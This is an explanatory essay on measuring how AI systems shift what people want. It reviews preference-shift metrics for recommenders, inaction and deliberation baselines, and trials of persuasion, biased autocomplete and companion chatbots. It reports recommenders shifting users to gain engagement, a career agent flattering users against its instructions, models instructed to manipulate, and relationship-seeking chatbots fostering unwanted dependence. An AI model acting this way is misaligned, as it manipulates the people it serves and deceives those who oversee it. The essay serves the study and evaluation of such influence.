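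They measure how far a recommender has moved someone with this formula:

D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

Here x_t is the item she chose at time t, u_t is her preferences at that time, and u_t^safe is the preferences she would have had under the baseline. The baseline can be random content or her initial preferences. E averages over the possible outcomes, and Σ adds up the steps. Suppose a recommender has drawn Ruth into watching investment videos. One of them has a value of 0.9 to her now but would have had a value of only 0.2 if she had been seeing random content, so it adds 0.7 to D.

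Carroll and colleagues call D a distance, but unlike an ordinary distance, it can be negative. This happens if Ruth would have liked the videos more under her baseline preferences. If her present and baseline preferences point 60 degrees apart, a video exactly halfway between them has the same value under both, so it adds nothing to D. D measures whether a less influenced Ruth would have valued what she now watches, so it can miss changes in her preferences that don't affect this.

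### What happened to the simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users because they could check its estimates only against preferences they already knew. These users began with preferences around 130 degrees on the circle. The researchers adapted an idea from an economic theory to model how preferences change: at each step, users tended to move towards preferences that would be easier to satisfy with the content they expected to see. The researchers also made users' choices more consistent when their preferences were around 80 degrees, and especially around 270 degrees, so that a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences there.

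One study compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement at the next step, with a far-sighted one, which maximised engagement over the whole period. Random content also changed what users wanted, moving their preferences mostly towards 80 degrees. Both recommenders moved them towards 270 degrees, the far-sighted one much more strongly.

The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. Each row uses a different set of preferences to value the same choices.

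| Preferences used to judge the choices | Short-sighted recommender | Far-sighted recommender | Far-sighted recommender with a penalty for shifting users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences they would have had with random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender scores higher than the short-sighted one, 7.49 to 5.71, when judged by users' current preferences. It scores lower when judged by their initial preferences (−0.08 to 1.99) or by the preferences they would have had with random content (−1.09 to 2.01). Anyone who looked only at engagement would have picked the far-sighted recommender, which changed its users more. D is the score under current preferences minus the score under the random-content preferences, which is 8.58 for the far-sighted recommender and 3.70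 for the short-sighted one.

For the last column, the researchers trained a far-sighted recommender to do well on all three rows equally, so its high scores in the lower rows are not surprising. The drop in engagement, however, was fairly modest.

These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, but an evaluator of a real recommender would have only the network's estimates. When Carroll and colleagues scored the far-sighted recommender from those estimates, they got 5.58 by current preferences and 2.05 by random-content preferences, so D was 3.53, less than half the true figure. The recommender with the penalty still scored higher than the one without it on both baselines. This suggests the method is better at showing which recommender shifts people more than at showing how much either one shifts them.

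The researchers built the simulation so that a far-sighted recommender would gain from shifting what its users wanted. The results show that the method can detect such a shift, but not that real recommenders cause one. Real people's wants also depend on their beliefs about the world, while the simulated users had only expectations about the feed.

The assumed choice formula is another weakness. The network still estimated preferences well when the researchers gave it a somewhat inaccurate version of the formula, but larger errors made the estimates worse. Poor predictions of real users' choices would suggest that the formula was wrong, but a wrong formula could still yield good predictions, because different preferences can produce the same choices. The model also defines "preferences" as whatever drives a person's choices at the moment, which may not be what she wants.

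### When a baseline becomes a target

A developer might want to use a baseline to guide an AI system as well as to test it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined what would happen. In the usual mathematical model, an AI system takes actions that change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The 2024 model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which determines how she would score each step. An action can change θ as well as the world:

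P(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

This is the probability of the next state of the world, s, and the next cognitive state, θ, given the current ones and the AI's action, a. Because θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as wants, the model alone does not distinguish a change in Ruth's goals from a change in her beliefs about teachers' pay.

Carroll and colleagues say that any claim of influence needs a baseline, and theirs is how θ would have developed if the AI had done nothing. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the paths that θ might take. They admit that "doing nothing" can be hard to define in practice. Researchers who study social media most often compare a platform's feed with one that shows the newest posts first, but others have used a different recommender, random content or no platform at all. Even a newest-first feed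 is not neutral, since it favours people who post often.

Ammann objected to AI that prevents legitimate changes in values, and under this definition, freezing someone's wants does count as influence. An assistant that kept its users at 7 would have an effect of +2, because people with no AI ended at 5. That effect is twice the size of the original assistant's, which was −1.

Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers learn what a user, Charlie, wants at a time when he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. If the chatbot's only goal is to satisfy those wants, it will probably encourage the same thinking for as long as he uses the chatbot, although he might otherwise have come to question that thinking. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may want more of the same.

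Serving a person's initial wants can also change those wants. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will urge him to become a poet, and once he does, he will hate being one.

Using inaction as the target can instead give an AI system a reason to undo the good it has done. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of a vase that will break if an AI agent does nothing. If the agent is rewarded for saving the vase but penalized for any lasting difference from inaction, its best plan is to save the vase and then break it. Likewise, an assistant that had corrected Ruth's mistake about her pension would have an incentive to confuse her again. One remedy is to compare each action only with doing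 nothing at that moment, so that the correction becomes part of the new baseline. But each of several hundred small nudges towards security might then look negligible.

### Why comparison with inaction favours doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues also considered allowing influence as long as it is clearly an improvement. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach

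where EU_θ is the total reward she would expect if she judged every step from cognitive state θ. In other words, everyone she might become has to think the policy at least as good as leaving her alone. The attraction of this rule is that nobody has to decide which of her possible selves is right.

The drawback is that any action fails if even one possible self would rather the AI had done nothing, while inaction always passes because it is compared with itself. The more an AI's actions can change what someone values, the more likely it is that at least one self will object.

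Two examples from Carroll and colleagues show a drawback of this rule. Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want to see more. Diana is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she had exercised, she would want it to nudge her even when she was tired. Carroll and colleagues give both cases the same numbers, so the rule recommends doing nothing in both. Most people would probably be glad of this for Bob, but many would think a nudge acceptable for Diana. The researchers conclude that the mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right action.

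The rule sometimes permits the AI to act. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided would be worst. The AI may therefore persuade Taylor to become either.

Ruth's case is harder. In January she would object to an assistant that would make her care less about useful work, so the rule would forbid it. But if she overestimated teachers' pay in January, she might also object to an assistant that would put her off teaching by telling her the truth about the pay. Carroll and colleagues mention judging by what a person would think if her beliefs were correct. That would remove the second objection, but only if someone could separate her beliefs from her wants.

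They compared eight goals that a developer might give an AI system, including this rule, and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious. Doing nothing is not always safe either, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues about AI agents in general. If Ruth misreads her pension statement and asks about it, an assistant that stays silent leaves her mistake uncorrected.

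### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

Kanwal and Tran would let a system influence people up to a limit. They compare it with a reference policy, which could be minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. At each time t, they measure the gap

Δ(t) = d(average wants with the system, average wants with the reference policy)

where d is some measure of distance. They then set two limits. The gaps added up over the whole period must not exceed a budget, B, and no single gap may exceed a maximum, δ. If evaluators cannot observe wants directly, they can compare what people in the two conditions choose when offered the same options.

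In the invented trial, suppose the gap between the assistant's users and the people with no AI grows by a sixth of a point each month and reaches one point in July. The six monthly gaps add up to 3.5. Suppose also that the gap between the assistant's users and the adviser's clients grows twice as fast, so that it reaches two points and its monthly values add up to 7. If B is 5 and δ is 1.5, the assistant stays within both limits when its users are compared with the people with no AI, but exceeds both when they are compared with the adviser's clients.

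Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on how fast wants may change, but in their formula it limits how large the gap may be at any moment. A gap that jumped from zero to 1.4 in a week would pass, while one that rose gradually to 1.6 over several years would fail. An evaluator worried about speed would do better to limit how much the gap grows each month.

The formula also compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. If the assistant raised the wish to change jobs by three points in half its users and lowered it by three in the other half, the average gap would be zero. The 2024 definition of influence would include this case, because it compares the whole range of ways people's wants might develop. An evaluator could detect some of these cases by comparing the spread of ratings in each group.

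Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the reference policy for others to choose. One way to choose the policy is to look for a process of forming wants that users would accept, such as a balanced discussion with other people.

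## Baselines taken from a process people would accept

People might go without AI, see random content or talk to a careers adviser anyway, but there is no special reason to think any of these would lead them to want the right things. Some researchers therefore start from a process that most people would accept as a good way to make up their minds, and ask whether an AI system influences people in the same way.

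Suppose the trial with ratings from 1 to 10 had included a fourth group, who spent several weekends on informed reflection, reading balanced briefings about different careers, talking with people who had moved and people who had stayed, and questioning employers. By July their average wish to change jobs had fallen from 7 to 3. The assistant's users were at 4 and the people with no AI were at 5. The assistant therefore put people off changing jobs compared with no AI, but left them one point too keen compared with informed reflection. The people with no AI were two points too keen by the same standard, so leaving people alone no longer counts automatically as acceptable.

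### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the best-known process of this kind, the deliberative poll, in the 1980s. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts before taking the survey again. They don't have to reach agreement, and they answer the surveys confidentially, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group.

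*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals, while a control group of 844 only answered the surveys. Republicans and Democrats began at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals. Stanford News (2021) reported that after the weekend the parties were closer together on 22 of those, and significantly closer on 19.

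Fishkin and his co-authors say they don't rely on the briefing alone because, when earlier polls separated it from the discussion, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. A deliberative baseline therefore differs from one that only gives everyone the correct facts. Discussion may change what people care about as well as what they believe, and their rating of a proposal does not show which has changed.

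### Comparing chatbots with deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used this process as a standard for AI models. It took 65 proposals from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 American participants in all. Twenty-nine proposals, on taxes, benefits, voting and energy, came from America in One Room and two later polls in the same series. The other 36, on how chatbots should behave, came from the 2023 Meta Community Forum.

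The researchers recruited 4,088 people in the United States and randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six AI models. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, talked with the model and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average. The researchers didn't instruct the models to persuade anyone, only to keep their name and maker secret. The remaining quarter talked about travel, as a control group, because more than half the proposals were about chatbots and spending ten minutes with one might change people's opinion of them.

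About 44 per cent of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views, though Graham and Coppock's experiments give reason to distrust such answers. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot ones. These averages ignore direction, so they include the random variation that appears whenever people answer a question twice.

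In their preregistered main test, the researchers compared each proposal's average shift in the conversations with its average shift in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support among the deliberators tended to also gain it among people who discussed them with a chatbot. The association was significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), where p is the probability of seeing an association at least that strong if none existed. The travel group showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

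This is good evidence that discussing the topic made a difference, but the contrast with the travel group is weaker evidence than it looks. That group was a third the size of the other, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. A direct test of whether the two associations differed would be more convincing.

A correlation can also miss differences in the size and direction of shifts. Suppose deliberation shifts support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1, and conversations with a chatbot shift it by +0.6, +0.5 and +0.4. The correlation is perfect because the proposals come in the same order and the spacing is proportional. Yet the chatbot moves people less than deliberation does on the first proposal and in the opposite direction on the third. An evaluator would have to compare the size and sign of each shift too.

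The chatbots did not reproduce one well-known effect of deliberation. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points (p = 0.02). After the chatbot conversations, it hardly changed (+0.03, p = 0.71). The researchers had not preregistered this comparison. They had planned to look at the overall spread of opinion, which fell in the polls. It rose slightly after the conversations, but that rise did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07).

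Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. Another possible explanation is that a Democrat talking to a chatbot never meets a Republican. Deliberation may not account for all the narrowing in the polls. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues found in *Beyond Polarization* (2026) that opinions also converge among people who take the survey twice without deliberating. Across the four countries of the 2023 Meta forum, the variance of opinion on a typical question fell by 9.3 per cent among deliberators and by 5.8 per cent in the control group.

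All six models date from 2025 and had similar effects, but newer models could influence people differently. The study measured policy attitudes, which mix beliefs and wants, so it does not show that the chatbots changed what people want. Their influence on these attitudes partly resembled that of deliberation, but this does not show that any change in wants was acceptable.

### The right direction for the wrong reasons

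In a separate essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that a model could move people in the "right" direction by using faulty arguments or giving only one side. Suppose informed reflection makes people less keen to become teachers because they learn how many evenings teachers spend marking. An assistant could cause the same drop in interest by inventing a story about school closures. Both groups would end at 3, and the benchmark would give the assistant full marks.

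The researchers call their benchmark procedural because its standard comes from a process of deliberation rather than from anyone's view of the correct policy. But it measures only the AI model's results, not how the model achieves them. They recommend using it alongside tests of whether a model leaves people with true beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly. Those tests would detect the invented school closures, but perhaps not a habit of praising secure salaries, which involves no false statement.

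The benchmark also assumes that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly for good reasons. Goyal and colleagues examined another poll, in which 617 people at American colleges and other post-secondary institutions deliberated in 116 groups. They used a language model to score 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When a group's average score was one point higher, its members' ratings of the proposal shifted 1.6 points further in its favour on the ten-point scale. Ratings shifted 1.2 points further even among members who had said nothing about that proposal.

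The association was stronger where speakers justified their views, but not where they introduced new ideas. Goyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people take up well-reasoned arguments. But they counted a statement as justified if it included examples or anecdotes, and a moving anecdote can persuade people without being a good reason. People may also have just gone along with the group. The study was observational, so it cannot show that the discussion caused the shift. The briefing may have changed people's minds before anyone spoke.

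Opinions may also change again after deliberation ends. A teaching page on America in One Room, PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), says that participants moderated their attitudes in the short run, and includes a question for students about why people went back to their old views. But *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that deliberators differed from the control group in how they voted about a year later, and attributes this to greater political engagement. An evaluator who uses deliberation as a baseline therefore has to decide whether to use people's views from the end of the event or from a year later.

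### Who chooses the process

Polsby objected to outsiders choosing which outcomes matter without regard to what residents want. A deliberative baseline partly meets this objection, because the evaluator does not decide which way opinions ought to move and may even dislike the direction deliberators take. The benchmark can also produce evidence against a model, since its designers say a correlation of zero, or especially a negative one, would be cause for concern.

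But outsiders still choose the questions, the briefing and the experts. How much this matters depends on the poll. America in One Room answers Polsby fairly well. Its organisers took most of their five issue areas from a survey of what the public hoped to hear discussed in the presidential campaign. Candidates or other policymakers were already debating the proposals, and experts with opposing views checked the briefing.

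The Meta Community Forum, which supplied more than half of the benchmark's proposals, is more exposed to his objection. Meta ran the poll with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and a research firm, and chose the countries (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Meta also makes Llama 4 Scout, one of the six models in the benchmark. An advisory committee vetted the briefing, and nothing in the report suggests that it was slanted. Still, if a briefing were too favorable to chatbots, a model with the same bias would score well.

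The people who set the standard were not quite a random sample of the public either. In the United States, the polling firm interviewed 4,082 people, of whom 1,357 were interested in taking part. It invited 968 of those, and 393 completed the process. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but not fully for participants' interest in spending a weekend discussing chatbots. Between the two surveys, the share of American participants who had used a chatbot like ChatGPT rose from about 60 to 71 per cent, so chatbots may have influenced some of the opinions that the benchmark uses to judge them.

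Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can choose a briefing from a "view from nowhere". They also note that deliberative polling grew out of Western liberal democracy, and that people in communitarian or Confucian traditions may not share its assumptions about good influence. All their data came from Americans. The Meta forum also ran in Brazil, Germany and Spain, so researchers could repeat the comparison there. But even if chatbots and deliberators agreed in Brazil, that would not show that Brazilians accept deliberation as the right standard.

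Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect to need new data soon for many of the questions they kept. Chatbots change especially fast. By October 2024, Meta and the Stanford lab were already asking new participants about AI agents that act on a user's behalf, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Simulating new polls would be cheaper, but in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), a simulation of a South Korean poll reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor how they changed.

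An AI model might also do better than the poll. If the briefing contained an old figure and the model supplied the current one, the two could move people in opposite directions, and the model would lose marks for giving the correct figure. The researchers therefore advise against training models to match the polls and recommend investigating large differences one at a time. They would worry most about differences that benefit the company that made the model.

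The standard is harder to apply to Ruth. Fellow citizens have a claim to be heard about taxes because they will all live under the same law, but strangers have no such claim over whether she becomes a teacher. Deliberation could still help her think, and an evaluator could actually run the invented fourth group. But its average of 3 would describe people who hoped to change jobs as a group, and the same weekends might have left Ruth more determined to leave her job.

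### Asking the person herself

Another possible standard is the person's own view of the change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that measuring what a recommender caused cannot show whether it did anything wrong, because some users welcome the change. They object to the random-content baseline of Carroll and colleagues for this reason. A recommender might lead two people to like opera when random content would have left them indifferent. The baseline would treat them alike even if only one had hoped to acquire the taste.

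People can have meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, that concern wants they do not yet have. One author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. On this view, a system can wrong people by pushing them towards wants they would rather not have, or by keeping them from wants they hope to develop.

Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences make a good standard partly because they are more stable than ordinary preferences. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they concede that a serious illness can change even these deeper wishes, and that a recommender might too. The recommender could first change what a user wants to want, then change her wants with her full approval. They leave open how easy this would be.

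Kanwal and Tran propose a related test, which they call reflective endorsement. It asks how far a person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available alternative to what happened:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is what the person wants at the end, D is her dissatisfaction and ε is the most dissatisfaction the evaluator will tolerate. This criterion is attractive because people often resent something at the time and are glad of it later, as with hard training or honest criticism.

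But the system under test may have shaped θ_T. Suppose Ruth talks to the assistant for months and then lets the deadline for teacher training pass. The table uses the earlier scores for her two jobs to show what she would think in July if the assistant had changed her priorities by different amounts.

| Weights on usefulness and income in July | Payroll's total | Teaching's total | Ruth's view of having stayed |
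|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5, as in January | 5.5 | 6.0 | She regrets it |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 5.65 | 5.9 | She regrets it, but less |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 6.4 | 5.4 | She is glad |

The more the assistant changes her, the better it does on the test. Kanwal and Tran combine endorsement with other constraints, including their limit on how far a system may move people's wants and a requirement that it not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. The version of the assistant in the bottom row might break the limit, but then the limit would be what rules it out, and the endorsement would add little.

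An evaluator can learn more from regret than from approval, since even Ammann's convert to the jazz cult would presumably approve of how she had changed.

### Asking before, and asking after time away

One fix is to ask people what changes they would accept before they use the system. In January, the evaluator could ask Ruth whether she would be content to care more about security by July, and what kinds of influence on her plans she would accept. If she has not used the assistant yet, it cannot have shaped her answers. Ashton and Franklin compare such consent to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content in advance. They would have a recommender ask users for consent before showing them anything likely to change their preferences.

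This requires somebody to predict the change, which a developer who hasn't noticed the assistant's habit can't do. Ruth may not be able to judge the change in advance either, since she would learn what teaching is like partly by doing it. And treating her January answers as final would let her earlier preferences override anything she discovers later. It would probably be better to ask her about methods than about results. She can say in January that she is happy for facts and arguments to change her mind, but not constant repetition, without knowing where the facts will lead.

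The other fix is to ask users again after a period away from the assistant. They would stop talking to it in July and answer the same questions in September. If Ruth's interest in teaching returned, the assistant had probably been suppressing it. The experiment that removed people's access to Facebook suggests that some effects of a system fade once people leave it. Kanwal and Tran mention asking for endorsement over a period of time instead of at a single moment, which would keep one good or bad day from deciding the result.

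However, a change that survives the break could be either well considered or deeply ingrained. A change that fades is ambiguous too. Participants in America in One Room apparently drifted back to many of their old views, so if the evaluator condemned every influence that wears off, she would condemn deliberation as well. She would also need a comparison group on the same timetable, and would have to check that users had not switched to another assistant during the break.

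She could also show the control group, whom the assistant has not influenced, what the assistant does, including its habit of praising secure salaries. She could then ask whether they would accept that influence on their own plans. Or she could ask the wider public in a deliberative poll. Participants in the 2023 Meta forum considered some questions of this kind, including whether chatbots should be able to use conversational tactics to draw out a user's deepest thoughts and feelings, as long as the user is informed.

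A deliberative poll used this way would help decide which methods of influence are acceptable, and the evaluator could search the assistant's conversations for methods the deliberators rejected. The evaluator would then not have to rely on Ruth's approval in July to judge what had happened to her since January. But a majority might accept tactics that she would refuse, so the evaluator would still need her answers from January.

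## What experiments on people have found

Most randomised trials of AI influence last less than an hour and measure people's opinions on public policy. A few run for days or weeks and cover careers, advice or companionship. These longer trials are closer to the hypothetical trial of people who hoped to change jobs.

### Suggestions that people did not notice

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI writing assistant could influence users without arguing with them. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about a social issue while an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side offered to complete their sentences. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.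 In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant expressed attitudes closer to its position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

Most participants thought the AI's suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the bias or the change in their own attitudes. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also changed people's attitudes more than ready-made arguments did.

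The researchers attribute the shift to users in effect writing the biased views themselves, since writing a view can change the writer's attitude. But Particle.news reports that people shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text. If so, this can't be the whole explanation, and reading the suggestions may have been enough to shift people's views.

The experiments measured attitudes. So did an earlier one, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Such attitudes mix beliefs and wants, but the method of influence resembles what happened to Ruth, whose assistant never argued that security matters most but kept writing as if it did.

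### Persuasion by supplying claims

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved people by about 12 points.

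The researchers also told the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Newer experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), point to the same mechanism. They compared AI models with people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better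 than debaters who had had extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

If AI models persuade mainly by supplying claims, they are probably changing what people believe about a policy more than what they care about. But someone who hears 37 claims about the cost of a policy may also start to care more about cost. The trials did not measure beliefs and wants separately, so they cannot show which changed more. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations, also relied on belief ratings taken right after the chat.

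The Google DeepMind experiment on manipulation, which compared talking with a chatbot to reading one-sided information cards, measured one outcome closer to a want, which was people's preference between two food supplements. People whose chatbot was instructed to manipulate them were more likely to switch their preference than people in the other two groups. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how willing they were to give up bonus money for a trial of the supplement they had chosen. Akbulut and colleagues found larger effects in the investment task, where people who had talked with the model were more likely than the card readers to switch funds and to stake bonus money on their choice.

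Telling the model to manipulate people often made little difference to the result. In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its responses when told to, and in 8.8 per cent when told only which side to push. The two versions were about equally persuasive, but an evaluator who counted manipulative tactics would have thought the first was far more influential.

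### Action without a change of mind

An AI system can also get people to act on wants they already have. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some talked with an AI model that urged them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, and others had a neutral chat. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

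It also raised support for the petitions, but the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. With so few versions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. More convincing evidence is that supplying information about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

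The AI changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mostly among people who already supported it. Much of the increase in signatures therefore probably came from people who already wanted what the petition asked for. An evaluator would be wrong to treat the signatures as evidence of new wants, but would miss much of what the AI did by measuring only attitudes.

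### Trials about careers

The published trial most like Ruth's case tested an AI agent, built on GPT-4o, that helps young adults reflect on their careers. For four days, participants either talked with the agent or answered almost the same questions in a written journal. The trial ran first with 165 students and then with a national sample, of whom 224 finished. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) describes the results and examines the conversations.

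In the national sample, the AI group ended slightly less committed to their career plans than the journal group and slightly more doubtful about them. These differences were below 0.1 in standardised units. The AI group also became a little more flexible about careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of them. Whether these changes are good or bad for a participant depends on how well her original plan suited her.

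Nepal and colleagues then coded all 17,930 turns of the conversations from both runs to look for a cause. The agent praised participants in half its turns despite instructions not to flatter, but the praise was not linked to how they ended up. The journal asked for each decision once, while the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most to decide ended up the most doubtful. This seems like the kind of mechanism evaluators should look for, but people who were already doubtful may have hesitated more and so been pressed more. A further trial could test this by randomly assigning some people to an agent that asks only once.

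Commitment to a career plan is closer to a want than an opinion about tax is, though it too depends partly on beliefs.

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, asked more directly whether people's goals felt like their own. They randomly assigned 517 working adults in Britain and the United States to set three career goals after talking with an AI coach for about 22 minutes, after filling in a reflective questionnaire, or with no help. Two weeks later, the coached group reported more progress than the group with no help (3.45 against 3.02 on a seven-point scale), but not significantly more than the questionnaire group (3.34).

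The researchers also measured "self-concordance", which is roughly how much people pursue a goal because they want to rather than because they feel they ought to. Self-concordance did not differ between the groups, but the coach made people feel more accountable for their progress. The coach seems to have helped people act on their goals without making those goals feel more their own.

A trial at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen may provide more direct evidence. The trial, registered as *Experimental Study on the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), is about people's career preferences.

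### A month with a companion-like chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studies whether people come to want an AI system more even as they enjoy it less. Research on addiction separates liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys.

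Researchers altered the inner workings of an AI model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A random half discussed emotional matters, while the rest debated policy.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was four points. Each week, people were sadder that their conversations were over, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end of the month, people who had used those versions rated their chance of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than people who had used the relationship-avoiding ones, after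 adjusting for their answers at the start, but their emotional and social health was no better.

About 23 per cent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

This trial comes closest to showing that AI changed what people want, although its evidence has gaps. When participants said they would probably seek AI companionship, they were partly making a prediction, which may reflect a new belief that such companionship is pleasant rather than a new desire for it. The relationship-seeking versions were still slightly more engaging at the end, so some people may have wanted more of them because they liked them better. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose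 the chatbot.

It is also unclear how much the month of repeated use mattered. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had only one session. A month later, the relationship-seeking versions had made no significant difference to how likely those people were to seek AI companionship. But they had not talked to the AI for weeks, whereas the people in the longer trial answered just after their last conversation. The longer trial may have found an effect because people had talked to the AI so often or so recently. Asking its participants again after a month without the AI would have helped separate these explanations.

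A shorter trial by another Google DeepMind team also suggests that repeated use matters. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek advice about relationships from an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some versions of the model had information about the user, from a survey or from earlier conversations, and one had none. How close people felt to the AI, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether the AI had this information. Taking advice from AI also affected how willing people said they were to seek advice from humans. Because every group used an AI, the study estimated the effect of repeated use by comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones. Some of the change could have come from answering the same questions every day.

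### What it means to find nothing

A trial may find no effect because it was too small. After dropouts and failed attention checks, Schimpf and colleagues analysed 323 people, or about 107 in each group. With groups of that size, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 0.27 standard deviations. The coach's effect on progress was 0.33 standard deviations, so the trial might well have missed an effect on self-concordance almost as large as that.

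A trial may also be too short to detect effects that accumulate. Suppose each conversation with the assistant lowers people's wish to change jobs by 0.02 points on the ten-point scale. If ratings had a standard deviation of two, a one-conversation trial with 2,000 people in each group would have a margin of error of about 0.12 points, so it would almost certainly miss the effect. But if the effects added up, 100 conversations over six months would lower the wish by two points.

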